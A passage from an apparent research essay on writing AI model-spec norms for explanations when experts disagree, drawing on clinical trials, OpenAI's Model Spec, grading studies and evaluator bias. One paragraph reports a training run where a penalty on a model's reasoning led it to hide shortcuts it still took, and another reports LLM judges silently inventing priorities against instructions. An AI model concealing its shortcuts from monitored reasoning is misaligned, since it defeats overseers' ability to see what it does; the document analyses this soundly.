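X, the written explanation, therefore gives laypeople higher average accuracy than Y, the bare prediction, unless the AI is wrong more than 42% of the time. But laypeople would do better with no AI than with X once the error rate passes 13.4/34.5, or 39%, and better with no AI than with Y once it passes 37%. So on average accuracy alone, X is the better choice whenever showing laypeople the AI's output helps them at all.

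This calculation counts every mistake equally, and a developer may not want to. According to Zewe, people who had read a written explanation were more confident in their wrong answers, which might make them less likely to get a second opinion. Suppose an error caused by bad advice counts *k* times as much as an error that good advice would have prevented. At the trial's error rate of one in six, the versions are equal when

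$$k = \frac{4.8 \times 5/6}{6.5 \times 1/6} \approx 3.7$$

If misleading someone is more than 3.7 times as bad as failing to help them, the developer should choose Y. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, misleading someone would have to be more than 14 times as bad. So an expert who prefers Y for a very accurate AI must either think that misleading people is much worse than not helping them, or doubt that the trial's results apply.

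These results are open to doubt because every participant saw an AI that was wrong in 2 of 12 cases. People who saw it fail more often would probably trust it less, which would change both the gains and the losses. The overall difference between the formats was also too small to rule out chance.

Using the average also means choosing how to weigh two kinds of error. Across all formats, the AI raised laypeople's accuracy on harmless moles by about 11 points. Half the photographs showed moles and the overall gain was about 6 points, so accuracy on melanomas can have risen by only about 1 point. A doctor who wants to prevent needless appointments would call that a success, while one who wants to catch cancers would see almost no benefit.

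### Formats that specialists follow into error

An earlier trial found that an explanation added little to the AI's prediction. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, recruited 35 neurosurgeons and trainees across Canada in 2021 and 2022 to grade brain tumours from MRI scans. The participants graded each scan alone, again after seeing the AI's prediction, and once more after seeing a heat map of the areas that led to it. Average accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map as well, but the last increase could be due to chance.

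The researchers had picked the heat map from 16 methods because it best reflected how the model worked, so even a relatively faithful explanation can be of little use. It showed the surgeons which areas had influenced the model's prediction, but not how. The heat map also had little chance to change their decisions, because they had already decided twice before seeing it. They changed 44 of 759 decisions after seeing the prediction and only 13 after seeing the heat map.

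The surgeons disagreed sharply about how well the heat maps matched their own judgement. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of the scores for a single map ranged from 2.4 to 3.0. Five of the 35 surgeons never wanted to see an explanation and three always did. If the maps barely affect accuracy, a developer could make them optional instead of spending a lot of effort reconciling those opinions.

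Other explanations have helped specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them did better, but 20 did worse.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful trial for someone writing a spec, because it compared forms of explanation that experts might well argue about. The trial randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work on 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

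Radiologists' accuracy rose by 12.2 points over working alone when the AI explained its reasoning step by step, but by only 2.5 points, which could be chance, when it listed alternative diagnoses. When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for step-by-step reasoning. The groups found the AI about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have revealed the difference. A panel might still have chosen the list, because doctors routinely work through alternatives, and many of the epilepsy physicians in the study by Liedeker and colleagues ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations.

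The comparison puts the list format at somewhat of a disadvantage. GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 65% of cases when it wrote lists and in 80% when it reasoned step by step. The radiologists therefore saw seven wrong diagnoses in the list format and four in the step-by-step format, and the seven may have included more tempting mistakes. When Spitzer and colleagues analyzed only the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer statistically significant. The trial is a good reason to test lists of alternatives before requiring them, but not a good reason to ban them.

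### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

Readers can also understand an explanation and still draw a false conclusion from it. Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally read correctly what each explanation showed. When a question went beyond the explanation, they rarely noticed, and they made up a rule to answer it.

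One explanation showed how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered his score. Four of the nine concluded that increasing the value of a fact with a negative number would raise the score, which does not follow. Seven assumed that the facts changed in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones. The judges who mistook hypothetical changes for real ones made a different error. Showing several explanations side by side did not reliably help, because people used the additional explanations to confirm what they already believed.

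Xuan and colleagues then tested a remedy on 316 people online. Some saw an explanation with a brief note. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation could not answer their question and why. A third group's chatbot also supplied another explanation that could answer it. Everyone later answered ten questions without the chatbot, and for six of them the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

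| Explanation shown | Note only | Limits stated | Limits stated and gap filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much each fact counted | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| How the score changes with one fact | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Scores also rose on questions that the explanation did answer, so the chatbots did more than teach people to answer "cannot tell". However, the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about ten, and no comparison group spent the extra time with an ordinary chatbot. The results still support the norm that an AI should tell readers when an explanation cannot show what they ask for, and then give them one that can. A panel might not have thought of this norm.

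Ratings might not have revealed the problem. An, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Misleading*, asked people to rate explanations that cited the evidence behind a correct scam warning but played it down, for instance as "routine account verification". They rated these explanations 3.66 on average for use of evidence and 3.00 for helpfulness. A rubric that awards points for citing evidence would give them to explanations that persuade people to dismiss a correct warning.

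### What experts and readers ask for

If the effect on readers is what counts, developers might let readers choose which outcomes to measure, but readers' choices differ from experts'. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten people who had received help with diet or maths to write criteria for AI answers.

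The experts wrote criteria based on facts and professional standards. One dietitian wanted the AI to recommend only cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. The lay users cared more about whether they could follow and use the answer, so they asked for plain language, clear headings and food within their budget. One asked for a list of every ingredient in the cereal. In maths, a teacher wanted the AI to wait after the first step until the student had done it, while a lay user wanted it to go through the solution from the beginning.

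Szymanski and colleagues describe the experts' criteria as having long-term value and the lay users' criteria as more short-term. That is a reasonable reading of each group's aims, but nobody measured whether the experts' criteria led to better diets or grades.

Both groups also changed their criteria after reading three AI answers. The dietitians wrote nothing about whether an answer was understandable before they read any, but wrote an average of 4.2 criteria each about it afterwards. Some of the added criteria corrected faults in the answers, such as recommending diets that one dietitian considered harmful. Others endorsed something the answers already did, and on these points the experts and lay users began to converge. A developer should therefore ask both groups which outcomes matter before they see any answers, and again afterwards. Otherwise, the developer may mistake approval of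 its current model for agreement about what readers need.

### When the goal is in dispute

Once experts agree on a goal, they can often use a trial to choose between two ways of reaching it. If Ames and Bose both want to see the patients who have pneumonia and few of those who don't, the returns to the clinic will show whose prediction was better.

Now suppose Ames and Bose disagree about the goal of explaining a suspicious mole. Ames wants people to see a doctor, while Bose wants them to understand the risk and decide for themselves. A hypothetical trial compares a firm explanation with a neutral one.

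| Version | Readers who book an appointment | Readers who can state the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 95% | 40% |
| Neutral | 85% | 80% |

Ames will choose the firm version for safety and Bose the neutral one for autonomy. A bigger trial would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't bring the doctors closer to agreement. If a reader understands the risk and decides to wait, Ames would count that as a failure and Bose as a success. The doctors do learn from the trial what each choice gives up, which is 10 appointments or 40 informed readers per hundred. If one version had done better on both measures, they could have agreed on it without settling their argument about goals.

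AI can also improve one real outcome without improving another. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports a trial in which people identified skin conditions correctly 22.8% of the time with AI and 7.9% with ordinary methods, but did not understand the next steps for their care any better. Whether the AI worked depends on whether it was meant to identify the condition or to get people the right care.

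The result can also depend on when the effect is measured. A full solution helps a student finish tonight's algebra, so it would probably do best in a trial that ended with the homework. The teacher who wants the AI to stop after one step is thinking of an exam in which the student has no AI. Doctors could face a similar problem if years of reading fluent explanations left them less able to diagnose alone. Spitzer and colleagues measured accuracy at a single point in time, and Xu and colleagues gave each person only 12 images, so neither trial could have detected such a decline. A developer could look for it by following some readers for several months and then testing them without the AI. Until someone does, an expert's warning about slow harm is an untested prediction, and a good result from a one-hour trial is no reason to dismiss it.

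## How should a specification be written where experts disagree?

Ames and Bose may never agree on whether an explanation of a suspicious mole should get readers to see a doctor or leave the decision to them, but the developer still has to decide what to put in its spec. If the spec leaves the question out, the model will do whatever its training happened to favour. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on writing specs, so the main examples come from the companies themselves.

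### Explanation norms in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI (2025) gave every norm in its October 2025 Model Spec a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule. The next levels down are for OpenAI's own system settings, companies that build products on its models, and users. Overriding a user-level default takes an explicit instruction, but a hint is enough to override a guideline, the weakest kind of norm. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

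Most of the norms about explanation were guidelines. Answers were to be "lucid, succinct, and well-organized", with the direct answer first and the reasons after it where appropriate. On length, OpenAI noted that thorough answers teach the reader more but redundant text wastes the reader's time. A separate norm called for longer answers on complicated or sensitive topics and shorter answers to simple factual questions, which leaves open how long an answer about a two-week cough should be.

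OpenAI told its models to express doubt whenever it "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to be more explicit when the stakes were high. The models were to use ordinary words, so a doctor who wanted a percentage had to ask for one. OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

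Two experts can accept that ranking and still disagree about when to hedge, because the model doesn't know in advance whether it is right. Suppose a hedge costs the reader *c* when the answer is right and saves the reader *b* when it is wrong. If the model is right with probability *p*, it should hedge when

$$p < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

An expert who thinks a confident error is four times as bad as a needless hedge would want the model to hedge whenever it is less than 80% sure, while one who thinks it is nine times as bad would want hedging below 90%. OpenAI's advice to consider the stakes is sensible, but it doesn't settle which of these experts the model should follow.

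### From style rules to five values

On 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI announced a version organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's reason was that more capable models take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company dropped most of its style rules.

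Several of the values still apply to explanations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, human agency includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and care includes following relevant professional norms. Following norms is good guidance where a profession has one, but it doesn't help with the disclaimer that Psychiatrist A thought unnecessary and Psychiatrist C expected in every reply, because they disagreed about what the norm should be.

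Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the change may be smaller than the headlines suggested. He objects to some of the cuts, which included whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, and argues that loving humanity was never a matter of style. People can therefore disagree even about which norms are "only style".

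His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on hard cases. This is a serious problem for disputed norms, because when experts read the same sentence differently, an example near the point where they disagree shows which reading the developer chose. The mental health replies that A scored 4 and C scored 2 would make much better examples than a reply both would fail.

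Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is its constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules for action and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue, and he thinks the revision, if anything, widened the contrast. An explanation norm written as a rule would be "state any doubt that would change what the reader does", while one written as a virtue would be "be someone who would not let a reader be misled". Experts would probably agree more easily on the second wording, partly because it leaves more undecided. A and C could both endorse it and still grade the same reply differently. The second wording is more useful in cases nobody foresaw, where a rule may not apply.

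Under either approach, it still matters whom the developer consulted. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a process in which any employee can propose changes, dozens have written text, and staff from research, safety, legal, communications and other functions review the text. The public contributes through feedback forms, published criticism and what OpenAI calls democratic inputs. For an earlier version, Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* mentions expert-reviewed test prompts and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. Outside doctors and lawyers may have influenced the safety and policy work that the Spec summarises, but OpenAI's account doesn't explain what happened when such experts disagreed.

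The company reports that its contributors often reach real consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely enough. This is encouraging, but colleagues at one company have more reason to agree than psychiatrists from rival schools do.

### Six ways to write a disputed norm

The right form for a norm depends on why the experts disagree. The wordings in this table are invented.

| Form | Example | Disagreement it suits |
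|---|---|---|
| Shared core | "Never give a dose that the evidence does not support." | One side has made an error |
| Conditional rule | "Give patients the two most urgent symptoms and nurses the thresholds." | Experts have different readers in mind |
| Default that users can change | "Put the advice before the reasons." | Tastes differ, and either choice does little harm |
| Telling the reader | "Specialists disagree about whether to treat this." | Standards differ, and the reader can use that information |
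| Ranked order | "If a warning makes the answer longer, keep the warning." | Experts want the same things but rank them differently |
| Leaving it to the model | No norm | Someone can check the result, or the choice hardly matters |

The shared core should require explanations to be accurate and faithful and to state important doubts, and no expert's taste should override these requirements. They still need careful wording, because the three psychiatrists agreed poorly even on correctness. The rule about doses gives raters something more definite to check than "Be accurate" does. Experts can't rate faithfulness, so the developer has to test it on the model itself.

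For uncertainty, the developer can specify which doubts the model must state and leave open how it states them. Some of the intensive-care clinicians wanted to know how sure the system was, but others did not want vague reasons. A rule requiring the model to disclose any doubt that would change the reader's decision is compatible with both wishes. In the October 2025 Spec, factual accuracy and the ban on lying were user-level norms, but the section on expressing uncertainty was only a guideline. A developer that wanted to include this disclosure rule in the core would have to place it at least one level higher, so that the model would not stop stating doubts because a user wrote casually.

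Conditional rules work when experts would agree if they knew who was reading. Psychiatrist B, who remarked that two raters might imagine different people, would probably accept different replies for different users. But the model often doesn't know who is reading. OpenAI's 2025 advice was to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. A model asked about colleges in Rochester should assume the user means Rochester, New York, and say so. If asked about a drug dose, it should presumably ask whether the patient is a child.

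A specification can set a default for whether advice or reasons come first, since a user who dislikes the order can say so. But many users will never change the default, so whoever sets it decides what most people read. The more a choice affects what readers understand, the more explicit the instruction to change it should be. OpenAI argues similarly in its 2026 account that truthfulness and objectivity are anchors for trust that should not drift without an explicit request.

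Telling readers that experts disagree is honest and respects their judgement, but it takes space and assumes that they can use the information. A lawyer preparing an appeal can use it, but a frightened patient may learn only that nobody knows. The statement must also reflect how many experts hold each view. If 180 of 186 physicians hold one view, "doctors disagree" is true but misleading. The October 2025 Spec had a norm against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists.

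### What happens when the model has to infer the norm

OpenAI gives a good example of a norm that it could safely leave to training. Earlier models needed to be told to show their working before answering a hard problem that required calculation. Newer models learn to do this in training, because the answer can be checked and working through the problem helps them get it right. The right amount of reassurance in a reply about anxiety can't be checked in this way. OpenAI argues that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make where values are involved.

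A model could try to pick up the norm from experts' behaviour, but it may pick up their habits as well. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn norms from behaviour, using 48 deliberately silly norms, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". A small language model joined a group of AI agents that shared their reasoning only with agents that followed the hidden norm, and replied "No response." to any others. With only a memory of earlier rounds, the newcomer largely failed to follow the norms, even when the researchers replaced the small model with a frontier model.

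It did better with an added component that inferred the norm and edited its messages. Wynn and colleagues then gave the group meaningless habits alongside the enforced norm. In one case, the norm was to include a certain symbol, and the habits were to include a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The component inferred that every message needed all four. In general, the better a model followed the real norm, the more of the habits it copied, and penalties for needless copying did not stop the copying.

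These agents inferred arbitrary rules during a conversation, which is different from training on thousands of expert answers. The result is still a warning for developers who hope to use examples instead of a written specification. Examples alone can't show whether the honey in a doctor's answers about coughs is part of the norm, but a written reason would, such as "include a home remedy so that the patient has something to do tonight".

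### When graders supply the missing priority

Suppose a spec requires explanations to be both complete and brief. One explanation of the cough names every warning symptom, and another fits on a phone screen. The spec doesn't favour either, so a judge that picks a winner has added a priority of its own. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls adding a priority without declaring it "silent value completion", and measures how often language models do it.

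Researchers generated 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers, and scored them on five yes-or-no criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. Six open models then saw only which answer was better on each criterion. The researchers explicitly told the models to choose an answer if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to return "underdetermined" if each answer was better on something. They also told the models not to invent weights or count criteria.

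All six models judged every clear win and every exact tie correctly. But on the 1,345 pairs where the criteria conflicted, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two answers. Of the 2,233 winners the models had named, only 577, about a quarter, won in both orders. All 577 had won more criteria than the other answer, although the instructions had banned choosing a winner by counting criteria.

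Whoever divides up a rubric has an influence that is easy to miss. If a judge tends to count criteria, an expert who splits completeness into four items and leaves brevity as one gives completeness about four times the weight, even if nobody on the panel has argued that it matters more.

Those six models ran without step-by-step reasoning. With it, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements, so stronger judges can follow a stated rule almost perfectly, but they cannot follow a priority unless someone states it. When GPT-6.1-sol, a leading reasoning model, read full answers under a rubric that stated no trade-offs, it did not state its own priority in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. The Thai bar examiners had the same problem where their grading rules left a gap.

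A spec doesn't need exact weights to close such a gap. Let *x*ₖ be how much better the first answer does than the second on criterion *k*, and let *W* be all the sets of weights that the spec allows. Pan and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest possible lead for the first answer:

$$u_{\min} = \min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k \qquad u_{\max} = \max_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k$$

If the smallest lead is above zero, the first answer wins under every permitted weighting. If the largest lead is below zero, the second answer wins. Otherwise, the text is not enough to choose between them.

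In the cough example, the full explanation scores +1 on warnings and −1 on brevity. If warnings have weight *w* and brevity has 1 − *w*, its lead is 2*w* − 1. If the spec sets no limits on *w*, the lead can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the spec doesn't determine which explanation is better. If the spec requires warnings to carry at least 60% of the weight, the lead is at least 0.2 and the full explanation wins. Ames and Bose don't have to agree on whether the right weight is 65% or 90%.

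Such a sentence settles only disagreements about priorities. Pan and colleagues also applied the strict rule (better on something, worse on nothing) to human ratings of AI answers. When they used each rater's own scores, the rule contradicted that rater's overall choice only 0.6% of the time. When they used the average of other raters' scores instead, it contradicted the choice 28.8% of the time. So if two doctors disagree about whether an explanation is clear, ranking clarity above brevity won't resolve their disagreement.

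The findings also suggest that when a spec doesn't rank its considerations, raters and LLM judges will rank them case by case, and training will turn their choices into the model's behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 norm on length, for example, listed considerations without ranking them, and Mowshowitz points out that the five new values often conflict. OpenAI itself advises that a spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language".

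No document can rank every pair of norms, since ten norms already make 45 pairs. A developer could rank the pairs that conflict often or matter most, and let its judges return "undecided" on the rest. People would review the undecided cases, and the developer would use them to choose which sentence to add next.

### Recording the argument

By the time a developer publishes a norm, the objections to it are usually no longer visible. For *MultEval* (2026), Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked in teams that evaluate language models, five of them on the same teaching chatbot. Typically one dominant person or group had the final say over the criteria. One participant described a team that ignored some requirements and "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do". Experts often joined only after the developers had a version they were satisfied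 with. They wanted to consult colleagues, but some wanted time to think alone first.

Chiang and colleagues built MultEval, a web tool for writing an LLM judge's criteria as a group. The criteria appear beside a set of AI answers, with green or red dots showing whether the judge passes or fails each answer. Anyone in the group can propose a change and attach examples. The others review the proposal alongside the results it would produce, and the tool helps them work out why they disagree. It also keeps the history of proposals, so a later reader can see what the group rejected and why.

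If Psychiatrist C proposed the criterion "states that the reply comes from an AI", the group would probably see most of the 360 mental health replies turn red. Psychiatrist A could then attach a reply that referred the user to a professional without mentioning AI, and ask what was wrong with it. They would be arguing about a particular reply instead of the word "boundaries", and the answer might become a condition in the norm.

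The evidence for the tool is limited to a case study of one team of experts who wrote criteria for a teaching model. Chiang and colleagues found that the tool made negotiations over vocabulary, detail and authority more visible and easier to manage, but they didn't show that the resulting criteria were better. A record of objections lets the developer reopen a decision when new evidence arrives without guessing what the original argument was, though a project leader can still ignore the objections.

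### One clause, three drafts

The disagreement between A and C is a good test for these forms because a rater who had read all three relevant passages of the October 2025 Spec could have defended either grade. One guideline discouraged reminding users that the model is an AI, since they may find it condescending. A stronger norm called for a concise disclaimer on medical advice, which could be a statement that the model is not a professional, a recommendation to see one, or both. Yet in an example where a user talks of suicide, OpenAI marked a reply beginning "I am not a therapist" as a violation, without explaining what was wrong with it.

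Two invented cases show how different wordings would work. In the first, a woman starts a conversation with a chatbot by asking why panic attacks make her chest feel tight. In the second, a man has talked to the chatbot every night for a month. He writes that he has stopped seeing his therapist because the chatbot understands him better, and that he sometimes hopes he won't wake up.

The simplest draft is a single rule:

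> Every reply about a user's mental health must state that it comes from an AI and not from a mental health professional.

Anyone can check whether a reply complies, and C would presumably be satisfied. The woman gets a clear explanation of chest tightness with a sentence she didn't need, repeated with every follow-up question. The man needs the reminder more, but a reply that opens with it and doesn't mention the crisis line until the third paragraph would comply just as well as a good one. It might also be the kind of cold answer B feared would make people close the chat.

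A conditional rule tries to separate the two cases:

> Say that the reply comes from an AI, not a mental health professional, if the user asks, treats the model as a therapist, or uses it in place of one. Otherwise, leave this out. If the user may be in danger, first explain how to get help now.

The woman now gets only her explanation. The man first gets the crisis line, and then perhaps "I'm an AI, so I can't check on you tonight, but your therapist can." The reminder now helps explain why he should call someone. The weakness is that the model has to detect the condition. The man said outright that he had left his therapist, but many people would only hint at it.

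The last draft is a default with its reasons:

> In a conversation about the user's mental health, say once, in the first reply, that the reply comes from an AI, not a mental health professional. People may otherwise rely on the model for things it cannot do, such as noticing that they look worse or sending help. Users may turn this off, because repeated reminders can seem cold.

The woman reads the sentence once, but the man's case reveals a gap in the draft. Suppose he turned the statement off three weeks ago. The draft's permission to turn it off suggests that the model should leave it out, but the reason for the statement applies to him more than to almost anyone. The draft doesn't rank the permission and the reason, so each rater or judge would have to, just as in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. It needs one more sentence: "Repeat the statement, even if the user has turned it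 off, when the user may be in danger and is relying on the model in place of a person."

| Draft | Woman with panic attacks | Man who left his therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Single rule | Statement in every reply | Statement required, possibly before the crisis line |
| Conditional rule | No statement | Crisis line, then the statement |
| Default with reasons | Statement once | Unclear if he turned it off, until the draft ranks the two considerations |

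The conditional rule gives the best replies in these two cases, but only because the model recognised the man's situation. If tests showed that it missed three in ten people who were using it in place of a therapist, those people would never get the statement, whereas the default would give it to them at least once. So the choice between these two drafts depends partly on how often the model recognises such people. The developer can measure this by writing direct and indirect messages, as the psychiatrists' study did, and counting how many the model recognises. The single rule makes sense if the model recognises very few, or if a law requires disclosure in every reply.

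The developer should publish a short note with whichever draft it chooses, explaining that psychiatrists disagreed about reminding users in every reply and that the developer made the choice itself. It should also explain what could change that choice. For example, a trial in which constant reminders led more people to contact a professional would be a good reason to return to the single rule.

### Which text the norm covers

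All three drafts refer to "the reply", which the developer needs to define. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users see either a summary of it or none of it. A norm about explanations could apply to the answer, the summary or the reasoning, and applying it to the wrong one can do damage.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google reported that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this did not mean it took fewer, since the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

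Explanation norms could have the same effect. If a reward model penalized hedging in the reasoning, the model being trained might learn to leave out its doubts without resolving them. If experts scored the reasoning for sound clinical logic, the model might learn to write what a clinician would like to read, whether or not its answer depended on that reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausible explanations would then apply to the reasoning, the only text that might have revealed the problem.

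A summary of the model's reasoning needs its own norm. Because it explains the model, it should above all be faithful, even where the reasoning was untidy or unflattering. The mental health clause is about the answer, and it should end with a sentence that makes this clear to anyone who builds a rubric from it: "This clause applies only to the answer that the user reads, and no training reward may score the model's reasoning against it."

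## What goes wrong when the experts who designed a norm also judge it?

After a developer adds a norm to its spec and trains a model on it, someone has to judge whether the model's explanations have improved. The experts who wrote the norm are an obvious choice because they know the subject, understand the wording and already have a contract, but they also have the most reason to like the result.

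Suppose Ames, Bose and Cole, the three doctors from the cough example, spend several workshops on the norm "say what would change this conclusion". They start calling the warning symptoms "tripwires", and they end each example answer with a line that begins "Tripwires:". The developer trains a new version of its model on those examples and asks the doctors to score its answers against the old version's. They may prefer the new answers because they are better, or because they recognise their own work in them.

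### Rater capture and its causes

Rater capture is the tendency of raters to favour a norm or system because they helped make it or depend on the people who did. The term isn't established, and researchers study parts of the problem under other names, such as "allegiance" in psychotherapy, the "developer effect" in education and "demand characteristics" in psychology. At least five causes could affect the doctors' scores, and they need different remedies.

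| Cause | In the cough example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Pride in one's own work | Ames argued for including breathlessness and is pleased to see it | Hide which version wrote each answer |
| Criteria that match what the designers built | The rubric awards points for tripwires, which the new version learned to write | Add criteria from people who haven't seen the norm |
| A wish to please the developer | Bose likes the project manager and knows which version she hopes will win | Have a neutral party run the comparison |
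| Pay and continued work | Cole expects another contract if the project succeeds | Pay a fixed fee, and let someone outside the product team choose the raters |
| A shared idiom | All three find "Tripwires:" clear because they coined it | Use raters who never attended the workshops |

A rubric that matches the model would raise the scores even if all three doctors graded fairly, so hiding which version they were grading would not fix this. The developer may also have invited doctors who already liked its approach, and they would then favour the new version for reasons unrelated to the workshops.

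There seems to be no published experiment that compares experts who helped write a norm for AI explanations with similar experts who did not. The closest evidence comes from people who test their own school programmes, therapies and devices.

### Developers who evaluate their own programmes

In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) analysed evaluations of school programmes in the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government collection. For the same programme, studies that the developer conducted or funded reported average effects 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies.

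The comparison is within programmes, so the result isn't simply due to better programmes having developers who commission more research. Wolf and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they found some evidence that developers are more likely to leave disappointing results unpublished. An independent researcher usually has a funder who expects a report whatever the outcome, while a developer can decide not to release one.

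Outside graders would not prevent a developer from withholding unfavorable results, which is a separate problem from biased grading. A developer that ran five comparisons of its new explanations and published only the most favorable one would mislead readers even if no designer had graded anything.

### Tests that match what the programme taught

The choice of test also affects the result. Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, examined 645 studies of reading, maths and science programmes. Effects were roughly twice as large on tests the experimenters made as on independent tests.

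Gilbert and Soland (2026), in *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, used pupils' answers to individual questions to investigate why effects are larger on tests that researchers develop themselves than on independently developed ones. The gap was 0.14 standard deviations across 54 effect sizes from 32 randomised trials. One possible explanation was that researchers write questions about exactly what they taught. Pupils would then do far better on those questions and hardly better on others, so the effect would vary a lot from question to question. That variation did predict larger effects, but accounting for it only reduced the gap to 0.12, leaving most of it unexplained.

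The doctors' rubric could have the same fault. If it gives five points for a line of tripwires, the new version will earn them almost every time, and its lead will partly reflect how well it learned the rubric. But independent tests have a weakness too, which Gilbert and Soland call under-alignment. A general rubric for medical answers might give an answer the same score whether or not it mentions breathlessness, and so miss a real improvement.

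Slavin and Madden (2011) suggested that reviews of school programmes should exclude tests of material that only the experimental group had studied, or at least report the results separately. Separate reporting makes more sense for a spec, because a developer needs to know both whether the model follows the norm and whether following it makes the explanations better.

Tools that predict violence raise the same conflict of interest. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* finds that the developers of such tools tend to report better performance than independent researchers do. It also reports that the lead developer of one tool, an author of most of its validation studies, may receive royalties. The review adds that developers' involvement often reflects real expertise. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* excluded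 developers' studies from its main analysis, which removed nine of 36 studies and left no evidence on two tools that only their developers had validated. An AI developer that wants independent evidence about a norm therefore has to arrange it in advance.

### Therapists who believe in their therapy

Psychotherapy offers a closer parallel, because the inventor of a therapy sometimes trains the therapists and then helps run the trial. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) compared trials with and without signs of such allegiance, using 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses. The odds ratio was 1.31 times as large in the allegiant trials as in the others (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). So if other trials found that a therapy doubled the odds of recovery, allegiant trials would find that it multiplied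 them by about 2.6.

The ratio rose to 2.39 when a researcher had developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists. This is the closest match to doctors who write a norm and the example answers, then judge the model. But the figure is based on only six of the meta-analyses, and its interval runs from 1.15 to 4.99.

In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, however, the trials without allegiance had the more favourable results. For cognitive behavioural therapy the ratio was 1.07, which could easily be due to chance. The ratio was 0.99 where researchers had checked that the therapists delivered the treatment as intended, and 1.54 where they had not. The intervals for these two ratios overlap so much that the difference may not be real, so we can't conclude that such checks remove the bias.

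*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* (Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies with other kinds. It concluded that there was no clear evidence that allegiance affected outcomes, because the effect was significant in only two of five comparisons. But its figures for symptoms suggest a small effect that is hard to measure, rather than no effect. When the researchers showed no clear allegiance against humanistic therapy, it did better by 0.18 standard deviations at the end of treatment and by 0.21 at follow-up. Only the follow-up result was statistically significant, but the two estimates are almost the same size.

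Some researchers also doubt that the difference is bias, according to Dragioti and colleagues. People who believe in a therapy may deliver it better, so that their patients really do improve more. Similarly, the three doctors may score the new version higher because they can see what is good about it.

### "This phone uses my new player"

Strangers with nothing at stake can also be biased. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, showed men in Bangalore the same 21-second music video on two identical phones and asked which looked better, or whether they looked the same. The interviewer said that one phone used her new video player.

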